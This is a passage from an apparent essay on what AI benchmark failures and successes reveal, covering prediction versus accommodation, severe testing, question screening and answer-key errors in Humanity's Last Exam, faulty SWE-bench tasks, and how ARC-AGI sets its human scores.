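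*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes a systematic way to check whether a model fails at the final step of a task or at an earlier one. (MLLMs are language models that also handle other kinds of input, such as images.) Researchers list the earlier steps that the task depends on, then measure how often the model succeeds when it works alone, when they give it correct results for those steps, and when they give it false ones. A model that fails alone but succeeds with correct results can do the final step, so its problem lies earlier. The method can only rule out the earlier steps that researchers thought to list.

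### Predicting a failure or explaining it afterwards

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to distinguish good repairs to a theory from bad ones. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters keep and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust to fit the evidence. The programme makes progress if the adjusted hypotheses predict new facts and some of those predictions prove correct. Supporters of a hard core such as "language models cannot really reason" may reject each reasoning test that models pass, but on Lakatos's account they must also make new predictions about which tasks models will fail.

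Lakatos's view is part of a long dispute over whether a theory gains more support from facts it predicts than from facts it accommodates. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts an example by Patrick Maher in which prediction seems to matter. One person sees 99 coin tosses, recites the results and says toss 100 will be heads. Another person also says toss 100 will be heads, but wrote down all 100 results in advance and got the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person's prediction, because that person seems to have a reliable method.

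Others deny that it matters in itself whether a hypothesis was proposed before the data were seen. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible.

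John Worrall also denies that timing matters, but he thinks it matters whether a fact was needed to complete the theory. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can work it out from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. If the wave theory is true, the bands support a particular value for the wavelength, but they give little support to the theory itself, because it could have accommodated other values. Evidence that follows from the core of the theory without such adjustment does support the core.

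In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) warn that theorists who accommodate data, building a theory to fit results they already have, may fit it too closely. Measurements contain random errors, so a curve that passes through every point follows the errors as well as the real pattern, and will predict new points badly. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when theorists fail to guard against this. An explanation of benchmark failures can be overfitted too. Someone who studies a model's mistakes long enough may mistake coincidences for a pattern, and conclude, for example, that the model cannot handle symmetrical puzzles with more than three colours unless one of them is blue.

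Dellsén adds that accommodation also has an advantage. If a scientist designs a hypothesis to fit existing data, it is less likely that anyone manipulated the data to support it. Prediction may still have other advantages. The same concern applies to benchmarks, because people who have publicly predicted that models will fail have a motive to choose conditions under which the models fail.

Most of these philosophers now accept that successful prediction is often a sign of something else that makes a theory credible, such as a reliable method or the absence of adjustments made just to fit the data. It therefore helps to ask how easily a proposed explanation of a benchmark result could have fitted a different result.

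Suppose a model does badly at a set of games, and a researcher then says it failed because it cannot remember early clues. The researcher may be right, but poor planning or poor vision would explain the low total score just as well. In Worrall's terms, the result helps us choose among these explanations only if we have independent reason to believe the general claim that some missing ability caused the failure.

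Now suppose the researcher predicts that the model will succeed when a clue appears ten moves before it is needed and fail when it appears two hundred moves before, with everything else the same. An unreadable grid or a faulty scoring program would spoil the results of both versions. If the predicted pattern has a 60% chance of appearing when the memory gap is real and a 5% chance when it is not, seeing it multiplies the odds of a gap by 12. A forecast that models will score low, whether from ARC's designers or anyone else, rules out much less, because many faults in a test would also produce low scores.

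*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) likewise recommends that evaluators define the ability before testing for it, and check that the test can distinguish the ability from behaviour that merely resembles it.

Researchers who record their predictions before testing may find that they were wrong about what models cannot do. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of steering language models toward simple tasks, lists twelve predictions that the researchers made before running any of the six models. Six proved false, and the other six were only partly confirmed. The researchers expected a score between 0 and 0.05 for capitalising words, but the average was 0.473. For giving a word's first letter, they expected between 0.05 and 0.20, but the average was 0.632. If the scores on either task had been low, the researchers could easily have explained them afterwards.

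### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks the strength of a test's evidence for a claim depends on how hard the test would be to pass if the claim were false. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and there must be a high probability that the hypothesis would have done worse on the test if it were false.

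The hypothesis is that the model has a gap, so the hypothesis passes when the model fails the test. In the earlier example, a model without a gap would have passed the better test 90% of the time, but the worse one only 20% of the time. A failure on either test is consistent with the hypothesis, but only the better test is severe, because it would probably have exposed the error if the hypothesis were false.

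A claim can pass a severe test without being predicted in advance. Suppose a teacher calculates the average exam score of a class and then claims that this is the class's average. The claim was built from the data, but it passes about as severe a test as possible because it could hardly have fitted the data if it were false. Mayo objects instead to searching for a result without taking the search into account. In one case she discusses, researchers compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance.

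Searching for failures can also make a failure look like stronger evidence than it is. If an able model would fail any one test 10% of the time, and the tests are independent, there is an 88% chance that it will fail at least one of twenty. Someone who reports only that failure, and treats it as if it came from the only test run, will greatly overestimate its weight. The same problem can arise when test makers keep items because models fail them.

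Mayo argues that likelihood ratios can hide this problem, because they depend only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. Her opponents accept that the ratio stays the same when, for example, researchers decide as they go along when to stop collecting data. Someone using likelihood ratios can account for a search for failures by asking how likely the search was to find at least one, although the formula does not require this step. In the example with twenty tests, taking this step gives a ratio of at most about 1.1.

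Mayo's other objection is that the two hypotheses in a ratio may both be wrong. Seeing a white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it is little evidence that exactly 90% of them are white. Similarly, a near-zero score may be far more probable if a model has no ability to adapt than if it adapts as well as people do. But the score may be just as probable if the model can explore a game and learn its rules but cannot yet plan well enough to win.

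*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between an ability being completely absent, partially present and robustly present. Even strong evidence of a capability gap in the general sense does not show that the ability is completely absent.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) provides a good example of a severe test. It describes a rule that uses an early sign inside a network to predict that the network will later acquire an ability called induction. The sign had seemed reliable partly because it served no other purpose in networks that could not acquire induction. To try to break their rule, the researchers built a training language that gave the sign another use in those networks, and publicly predicted that the rule would now give false alarms. It did so in all ten runs in which induction could not develop. The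 sign had separated networks that acquired induction from those that could not in the earlier runs, but it was not specific to induction.

### When successes count for more than failures

Argyle and colleagues point out that one success can show that a model has the potential to do something, but one failure does not show that it lacks that potential. The success counts only if it did not come from leaked answers, lucky guesses or improper help. A failure shows only that the model did not do the task under those conditions.

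Passing a test can still be informative when most able systems fail it. On the faulty test described earlier, an able system passes 20% of the time and an unable one 5% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 4, raising the probability from 50% to 80%. A failure raises the probability of a gap only from 50% to 54%.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, argue that failures are more informative than successes. They were responding to the view that one success proves that neural networks can solve a problem, whereas a failure may come from an imperfection in current technology. Their main objection is that neural networks are very good at finding unintended shortcuts through a test, much as a student who cheats can get the same mark as one who understands the material.

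Both sides can be right about different tests. If a test has a shortcut, able systems might pass it 95% of the time and unable ones 80%. A pass would then raise the probability that a system is able only from 50% to 54%, while a failure would raise the probability of a gap from 50% to 80%, the reverse of the previous result. Whether a success or a failure counts for more depends on whether the test is more likely to fail able systems or to pass unable ones.

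The ARC puzzles show that it can be hard to judge how informative a success is. Their designers tried to prevent memorisation, but according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models that scored very well on ARC-AGI often used surface-level rules of thumb instead of the intended abstractions. This makes their high scores weaker evidence that they can reason abstractly.

The asymmetry also depends on the claim. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) cautioned that one failure is not reliable evidence that a model lacks a skill, and that one success is not strong evidence that it can do the task in general. A single genuine failure refutes the claim that a model can do something every time, while no number of successes fully proves that claim. Kodner and colleagues mainly asked whether neural networks work as models of human cognition. For that purpose, a network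 that behaves very differently from people is a poor model even if it solves the problem, although they accept that its failure does not rule out all other networks.

Repeated failures can also be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Deflating Deflationism* argues against drawing that conclusion from isolated mistakes, but accepts that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors could count strongly against an ability. Argyle and colleagues warn against reading too little into failures as well as too much. A team that always blames the prompt may spend a lot of time looking for an improvement it never finds.

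The number of failures needed to conclude that a model lacks an ability depends on how low a success rate would still matter. A model that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has a 61% chance of failing fifty times in a row, and it takes about 300 attempts to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%. If someone wants to use the model as a bookkeeper, a 1% success rate is practically useless, so a few failures are enough to rule it out. Fifty failures are too few to rule out a dangerous ability, because an attacker could try to use it thousands of times.

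## Tests built from questions that models fail

Counting a model's failures gives a reliable estimate of its success rate only if nobody chose the questions based on its answers. Makers of hard AI benchmarks often do choose them that way. They write candidate questions, run current models on them, discard the ones the models solve, and send the rest to human reviewers. Keeping questions because current models fail them, which we call selection on failure, affects both what a low score means and how many of the remaining questions are sound.

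### How Humanity's Last Exam got its questions

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam offered a prize pool of $500,000 for questions, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question made it into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper.

Phan and colleagues tested every question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before a contributor could submit it. They also tested questions without an image on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a short exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if only one model got it right, because a model can pick the right option by luck.

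*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the organisers' paper, reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. The reviewers gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it. Organisers and reviewers then narrowed the questions to about 6,000 candidates and finally to the 2,500 in the public exam.

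Reviewers were supposed to look for precise questions with a single, objectively correct answer, but they did not have to verify the whole solution if that would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions need graduate-level expertise, so five minutes would often have been too short to notice a mistake.

### What the launch scores could show

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organisers had used all four models to screen the questions and had removed almost every question that any of them answered correctly, so these models were bound to score low, whatever their ability. The scores would have been just as low if contributors had submitted only school arithmetic and the organisers had kept only the rare sums that every model happened to get wrong. The likelihood ratio of such a failure is about 1, because it would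 occur with or without a capability gap. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design".

The number of attempts is better evidence about these models than their scores. Only about one attempt in five produced a question that the models failed. If most of the other attempts failed because a model found the answer, the models together could answer roughly four fifths of what specialists tried on them. That figure overstates the ability of any single model, since a correct answer from just one of up to six models was usually enough to rule out a question. Contributors may also have given up on some questions for other reasons, or tried several versions of the same one. Even so, the figure gives a very different impression of the models' ability from a score of 8%.

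The scores were above zero because models do not answer the same way every time. Suppose a model answers each of 500 questions correctly 90% of the time and never answers another 500 correctly. It takes the test once, and the test maker discards every question it gets right. That leaves about 50 questions from the first group, which the model happened to miss, and all 500 from the second. When the model retakes these 550 questions, it gets about 45 right and scores about 8%, although its ability hasn't changed. Requiring several models to fail each question reduces this effect but does not remove it.

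Guessing can also raise scores slightly. About 24% of the exam is multiple choice, with at least five options per question, so a model that guessed at random on those questions and got everything else wrong could score almost 5%. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against treating small increases in scores near zero as progress.

A low score is more informative when it comes from a model that wasn't used to screen the questions, because nobody chose the questions based on that model's failures. DeepSeek R1, for example, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. Among models released after the exam, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%. These are still not independent tests of whether the questions are hard. Language models learn from much of the same text and make many of the same mistakes, so other models will often fail the questions that the screening models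 failed.

### An experiment that changed only the questions

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of screening directly. The researchers used 18 of the leading language models of the time, including several versions of BERT, which were much weaker than today's. They filtered each of four existing question sets with one model at a time. To do this, they trained many simple classifiers on that model's internal representations of the questions, then removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right.

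In one of the sets, MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, while guessing would have scored about 33%. The models were no worse at understanding sentences than before, so the filtered scores alone would have given little idea of how good they were.

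The filtered sets were also unfair to some models. Filtering lowered scores most for models built from the same base model as the filter, and the ranking of the other models changed with the choice of filter model. Phang and colleagues note that these ranking changes could partly be noise, because a few lucky answers can change the order when every model scores close to chance.

The filter also kept an unusually large share of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Annotators can disagree even when the official answer is right, because people can reasonably read a sentence in different ways, but a model that gives another reasonable answer may get no credit. Humanity's Last Exam screened its questions with models from three companies, which probably made it less unfair to any one company's models. However, using more models does not prevent contested questions from being overrepresented,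 and may increase their share.

### Why screening concentrates errors

An item has an answer key error, and is faulty, if its official answer is wrong or its question has no single right answer. Suppose a share *e* of the candidate items is faulty, and models solve each sound item with probability *p*. Assume also that models always miss the faulty items, since to match the key they would have to make the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

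Screening then leaves all the faulty items, which make up *e* of the original pool, and the sound items that the models missed, which make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*). The faulty share of what is left is:

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p))

If 50 of 1,000 items are faulty, and models solve 80% of the sound items but none of the faulty ones, a test built from the items they fail will contain 190 sound items and 50 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%. If the models solve 90% of the sound items, only 95 of those remain and the faulty share is about 34%. Faulty items therefore make up more of the test as models improve, even if the question writers are as careful as before.

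| Sound items that models solve | Faulty share after screening, starting from 2% | Faulty share after screening, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 10% |
| 80% | 9% | 21% |
| 90% | 17% | 34% |
| 95% | 29% | 51% |

The formula's denominator is the share of items that survive screening. For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts survived, so screening could have multiplied the original error rate by up to 5.4. At that maximum, an error rate of 5% among the attempts would have become 27% among the questions that reached reviewers. If reviewers had then caught half of the faulty questions and rejected no sound ones, 16% of the remaining questions would have been faulty, even if nobody had been unusually careless.

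Models sometimes agree with a wrong answer key. One question on the exam asked how long a single-dose ampule can be used after being punctured in a sterile environment, and the official answer was one hour. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, concluded with an independent expert that the ampule should be used immediately. The one-hour limit applied to vials. FutureHouse found a misleading slide that may have caused the mistake, and noticed that AI research tools that found the slide often gave the same wrong answer.

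Occasional matches like this make little difference. If models match the official answer on 10% of faulty items, the 21% in the example falls to 19%. Faulty items would no longer be overrepresented among the failed questions only if models matched the official answer on them as often as they solved sound questions.

The formula also treats the errors as already present before screening. Contributors trying to stump the models may make the problem worse by introducing new ones, because a twist that makes a question hard for models can also make its answer wrong. Another question on the exam asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter, and gave oganesson as the answer. FutureHouse objected that people have only ever made five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it as terrestrial matter.

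### What the auditors found

FutureHouse used one of its agents and outside experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse put the margin of error at 3.7 percentage points. In *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, Ríos (2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 questions and that the literature supported about half of the answers. Whether the remaining 20% or so were correct depended on how one interpreted the question.

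Phan and colleagues responded by asking experts to review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. They reported disagreement on about 18% of them, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. In another review, they found disagreement of 15.4%. They argued that such rates are normal for expert material, since doctors, for example, often disagree about complex cases. This is a fair defence of the question writers' competence, but a model still loses marks if it sides with the dissenting doctors.

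In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 (27%) without changes, repaired and re-checked 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because they lacked the expertise or evidence to decide. The other 73% did not all have wrong answers. Some of the repairs affected only the worked solution that accompanies each answer, which has no effect on scores. Many of the uncertain questions came from fields such as engineering and the humanities, where the auditors often could not establish whether an answer was right.

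The rise in scores after an exam is repaired gives an estimate of the share of questions with faults that affect scores. Zhai and colleagues tested leading models on the original and repaired versions of the exam, leaving out questions with images. Scores rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or official answer had changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed items. If its scores on the other items stayed the same, the changed items made up about 26% of the questions tested (9.95 / 38.04 = 0.26). Most of the other models' results give nearly the same figure.

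| Auditors | What they examined | What counted against an item | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 text-only chemistry and biology items | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health items | Experts disagree with the answer | 18%, or 25% with one dissenter |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 items | Auditors could not confirm the item unchanged | 73% |
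| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only items | Auditors changed the question or the answer | About 26%, estimated from the scores |

Apart from the 73%, which reflects a much stricter standard, these figures are close to what screening could produce from an ordinary error rate. They do not prove that screening was responsible, because people who write questions at the edge of their field may make many mistakes anyway. To tell the difference, auditors would need to check whether errors are less common in a random sample of the questions that the models solved.

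The repaired items provide some indirect evidence. A faulty item gets through screening however easy the underlying question is, so many of these items should be fairly easy once corrected. Each model in the comparison did better on the corrected items (43% to 52%) than on the repaired exam as a whole (29% to 48%). However, Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, which developed two of the tested models, used AI models to help find suspicious items and propose repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but some corrections may still have favoured the answers that models tend to give.

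Before the repairs, the models got between 8% and 20% of these items right, so the assumption that models always miss faulty items is only roughly true. One such item concerned a technique in which one language model drafts text and another determines how much of it to accept. The question asked what share of the draft would be accepted on average if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was less than 1, on the grounds that the two jobs use different computing routines, which produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the technique's theory implies.

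### How much of the gap is left

The errors explain only part of the models' failures. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on the repaired exam, at 48.2%, up from 40.4%. Even if it answered all 689 uncertain questions correctly and lost marks on them only because of faulty answer keys, its corrected score would be at most about 76%. It would still have failed roughly a quarter of the exam, all on questions the auditors had confirmed or repaired.

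Errors also limit how high a very capable model can score. If about 26% of the items are faulty and models match the official answer on 8% to 20% of those, a model that solved every sound question would score only about 76% to 79% on the original exam. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had recorded a score of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5. About half of the 44.5 points it missed may therefore have been impossible to earn honestly.

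The repairs do not remove the effect of screening on the scores of the models used in it. Adding ten points to o1's 8% would still leave it far below a perfect score, but its failures on the sound questions were the reason the organisers chose them. For later models, the gap that remains after the repairs is better evidence of something they could not do. Whether specialists would do much better on the same questions is a separate issue.

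### Rewarding questions that fool models but not people

Test makers can try to select hard questions without also collecting bad ones. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) proposed AdvScore, a measure that credits a question only if skilled people do better on it than skilled models. It builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

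The score for a question is:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. The quantity δ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly, which may be a sign of ambiguity. The quantity κ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the question distinguishes stronger from weaker test takers. If skilled people have an 80% chance of answering correctly and skilled models have a 30% chance, μ is 0.5. A δ of 0.25 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4, and a κ of 0.5 then raises it to 0.6.

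A question with a wrong answer key that both people and models miss has a μ of about zero, so its author gains nothing from it. An ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", where the answer may be Atlanta or Tbilisi, should also score poorly. Sung and colleagues used the measure to reward people who wrote questions for their benchmark, AdvQA, which scored 0.31. Bamboogle, an older set also designed to be hard for models, scored −0.21 because the skilled models now did better on it than the skilled people.

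AdvScore requires many people to answer each set of questions. Sung and colleagues collected answers from 172 people for AdvQA alone. That would be very difficult for Humanity's Last Exam, because only a few specialists might be able to attempt a given question. Choosing questions because people solve them also biases a test in people's favour, so AdvScore is better at removing faulty questions than at measuring the size of the gap between people and models.

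### The last unsolved items of an old test

Faulty items can build up among a model's failures even if nobody filtered the test for questions that models fail. Once models solve most of a benchmark, the few items they still miss are no longer a fair sample of it. If 2% of the items are faulty, and a model fails all of those but only 2% of the sound ones, about half of its failures will be on faulty items.

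SWE-bench Verified, the subject of OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), consists of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and it passes if the changed code passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 to remove faulty tasks, and three experts reviewed each task. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame.

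OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One set of tests could pass only if the model had created a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description did not give. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that had not been requested. For example, one set of tests covered three bugs when the description covered only one.

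The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark. But a model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95 tasks, so if it failed all the faulty ones, they would account for 86% of its failures.

Some models did pass faulty tasks, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. If the 31 tasks were among the 82, and a model that scored 80.9% also solved them, faulty tasks would make up just over half of its failures instead of 86%. Those 31 successes are also poor evidence of programming skill, because the model probably could not have passed without having seen the answers.

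Looking only at failures also cannot reveal tests that let bad solutions pass. OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a human-supervised automated search found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

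A score of 80.3% means the best model passed about 587 tasks, but by these counts only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass, and the engineers considered this the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Keeping only the questions that models fail makes them look worse than they are, but correcting only the faults that lower their scores has the opposite effect.

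### Selection among whole benchmarks

Entire benchmarks are also selected for model failure. Someone who finds that current models score 97% on a new reasoning test has little reason to publish it, whereas a test on which they score 3% can attract a lot of attention. A reader who sees only the published tests will think that models fail almost everything new.

Publishing only the tests that models fail could raise the share of faulty ones. Suppose people design 1,000 tests, and 50 have a hidden fault, such as an unreadable layout, that makes every model fail. If models pass 90% of the 950 sound tests and nobody publishes the ones they pass, 95 sound tests and 50 faulty ones remain. About a third of the published tests would then be faulty, compared with 5% of those designed.

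No one knows how many tests go unpublished, because they leave few traces. Test makers could help by announcing a benchmark before they run any models on it and publishing the scores whatever they are. Until that is common, models' failure on a newly published test is weaker evidence of a capability gap than it seems, particularly if the test's makers tried several designs before choosing one.

### Why test makers select hard questions anyway

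Selecting questions that models fail is useful because a test that every model passes can no longer show which is better. Phan and colleagues built their exam because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. Since then, models have continued to reach top scores on benchmarks quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench. If another model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark could not show whether that model was much better than GPT-6 Astra or no better.

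Item response theory makes this argument more precise. In the version Sung and colleagues use, the information a question gives about a test taker's ability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the test taker's probability of getting it right. This is largest when *P* is 50%. If two questions distinguish ability equally sharply, one that a model has a 98% chance of getting right provides only about 8% as much information as one it has a 50% chance of getting right. Replacing such easy questions with harder ones makes a test more useful.

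A question that a model has a 2% chance of answering correctly is just as uninformative as one with a 98% chance, so a newly screened exam provides very little information about the models used to screen it. The exam becomes more useful as later models start to solve some of its questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5's 17-point lead over o1 is more informative than o1's lead of about 5 points over GPT-4o, although part of GPT-5's lead may come from the screening against o1 or from GPT-5's developers having access to the questions.

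Choosing questions that current models fail is therefore easier to defend for comparing future models than for measuring how far current ones fall short. A test maker who wants to do both could set aside a random sample of the candidate questions before screening, have experts check the answers carefully, and also publish the models' scores on that sample. Such a score would have been much better evidence of what GPT-4o could do than the 2.7% it got on questions it had already failed.

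## What the human score means and how models are scored against it

Makers of AI benchmarks also choose tasks because people can solve them. ARC Prize keeps a puzzle or game only if enough people succeed at it, and then reports that humans score 100%. The average tester still fails many of these tasks, so the 100% score doesn't mean that an ordinary person can solve them all.

### The human score on each version of ARC-AGI

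For years, the official human score on ARC-AGI-1 came from two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), which reports these scores, also states that people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution could solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid jobs. Most received five random tasks, with three attempts at each. On average, they solved 64.2% of the public evaluation tasks. About ten people tried each of these tasks, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. The human score is therefore 64% or 99%, depending on whether it measures people's average performance or the share of tasks that at least one person solved.

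Pooling raises machine scores too. In the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, counting a task as solved if any entry solved it.

ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2 with a table that gives a "human panel" 98% on the first version and 100% on the second, even though the second is harder for people. The 98% appears to be the score of one of the two original testers, while the 100% means that at least two people solved each task. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a web summary of the technical paper, about nine or ten people tried each task, and ARC Prize excluded any task that fewer than two of them solved in two attempts. Some tasks require more than one output grid, and a tester who got any one of them right counted as a solver.

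ARC Prize has published several average human scores for ARC-AGI-2. The launch table gives 60%. Chollet and colleagues give 62% for all attempts at single grids, including those from rejected tasks, and 66% or 75% for the final tasks, depending on how they averaged. The last two figures seem to include the training tasks, where ARC Prize put the puzzles that most people found easy. Official model scores come from a harder, semi-private set. By one reconstruction from a chart in the paper, an average of 4.8 people solved each task in that set, which is 53% if nine people tried each task and 48% if ten did.

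When o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, it was far behind people by any of these measures. GPT-5.6's 92.5% is well above the average tester but below the panel's 100%. So the choice of human score matters little when models score close to zero, but it can determine whether models or people come out ahead when models score higher.

The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-3 likewise requires only two successful players per game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder, so people probably finish fewer of those.

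### What a two-solver filter lets through

A task can pass ARC Prize's filter even if very few people can solve it. Suppose only one person in nine can solve a task, and nine people chosen at random try it. There is a 35% chance that none of them solves it and a 39% chance that exactly one does. That leaves a 26% chance that at least two do, which is enough for the task to count as solvable by humans.

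| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance that at least two of nine testers solve it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 11% (one in nine) | 26% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 98% |

How many such tasks end up in the benchmark depends on how many were among the candidates. Suppose only one person in nine could solve each task in half of the candidate pool, and two thirds of people could solve each task in the other half. About a fifth of the tasks that passed would then be the harder kind. The average person would solve about 55% of the finished test, but its designers could still truthfully report that at least two people had solved every task.

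The filter also inflates the human average if the test makers calculate it from the same answers they used to choose the tasks. Tasks that only one person in nine can solve, but that pass the filter, will have had 2.3 solvers out of nine on average, because similar tasks that happened to get too few solvers were removed. The test makers would need new testers to get a fair average.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark of short tasks meant to be easy for people, and its results show how much selection can change a human score. Four people tried each of 315 candidate tasks and got 80.3% right. The researchers dropped every task that fewer than three of the four had solved, and further selection left 136. The same people got 90.8% of those right. Some of this increase is real, because the remaining tasks are easier. But the score had to be at least 75% whatever the tasks were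 like, because at least three of the four testers had solved each one.

ARC Prize's filter guards against the answer key errors that affect Humanity's Last Exam. Two strangers are very unlikely to both produce the same wrong grid as the answer key, and the filter would exclude a game that nobody can finish. The filter is less effective against ambiguous tasks, since two people may happen to choose the designer's interpretation. ARC Prize acknowledges that some puzzles are ambiguous, which is one reason it allows two guesses.

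### Composite humans

Some benchmarks compare models with a human score that combines several people's answers. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), most tasks in SuperGLUE, a popular set of language tests from 2019, used the majority vote of five workers as the human answer. If each worker has an 80% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. A model that scored 90% would then do better than each worker but still fall below the human score.

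Another approach uses a high percentile. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes a test that 517 people took online, with 20 attempts at each problem. The researchers thought that low scores often reflected a lack of effort, so they used the 80th-percentile score on each problem as the human result, which they describe as the performance of an average engaged person.

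A composite human score built from the 80th-percentile result on each problem could be much higher than the average person's score. Suppose a test consists of pass-or-fail problems, and a different six of the 20 people solve each one. The 80th-percentile result on every problem is then a pass, so the composite human scores 100% although the average person scores 30%. Taking the 80th percentile of people's total scores would avoid this, but only if each person had tried enough problems to have a meaningful total.

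### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

ARC-AGI-3 also uses the human results as a baseline for counting moves. The score for each level that a model finishes is:

level score = (human moves / model moves)²

If people need 10 moves and the model uses 20, it earns (10/20)², or 25%. If it uses 100 moves, it earns 1%. A level that it doesn't finish earns nothing. A model that uses fewer moves than people can earn at most 115% for a level. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies this cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%, as does ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*.)

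The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels that the model finished. A model that finishes only the first two of five levels can earn at most (1 + 2)/15, or 20%, however few moves it makes. The total score is the average over all games.

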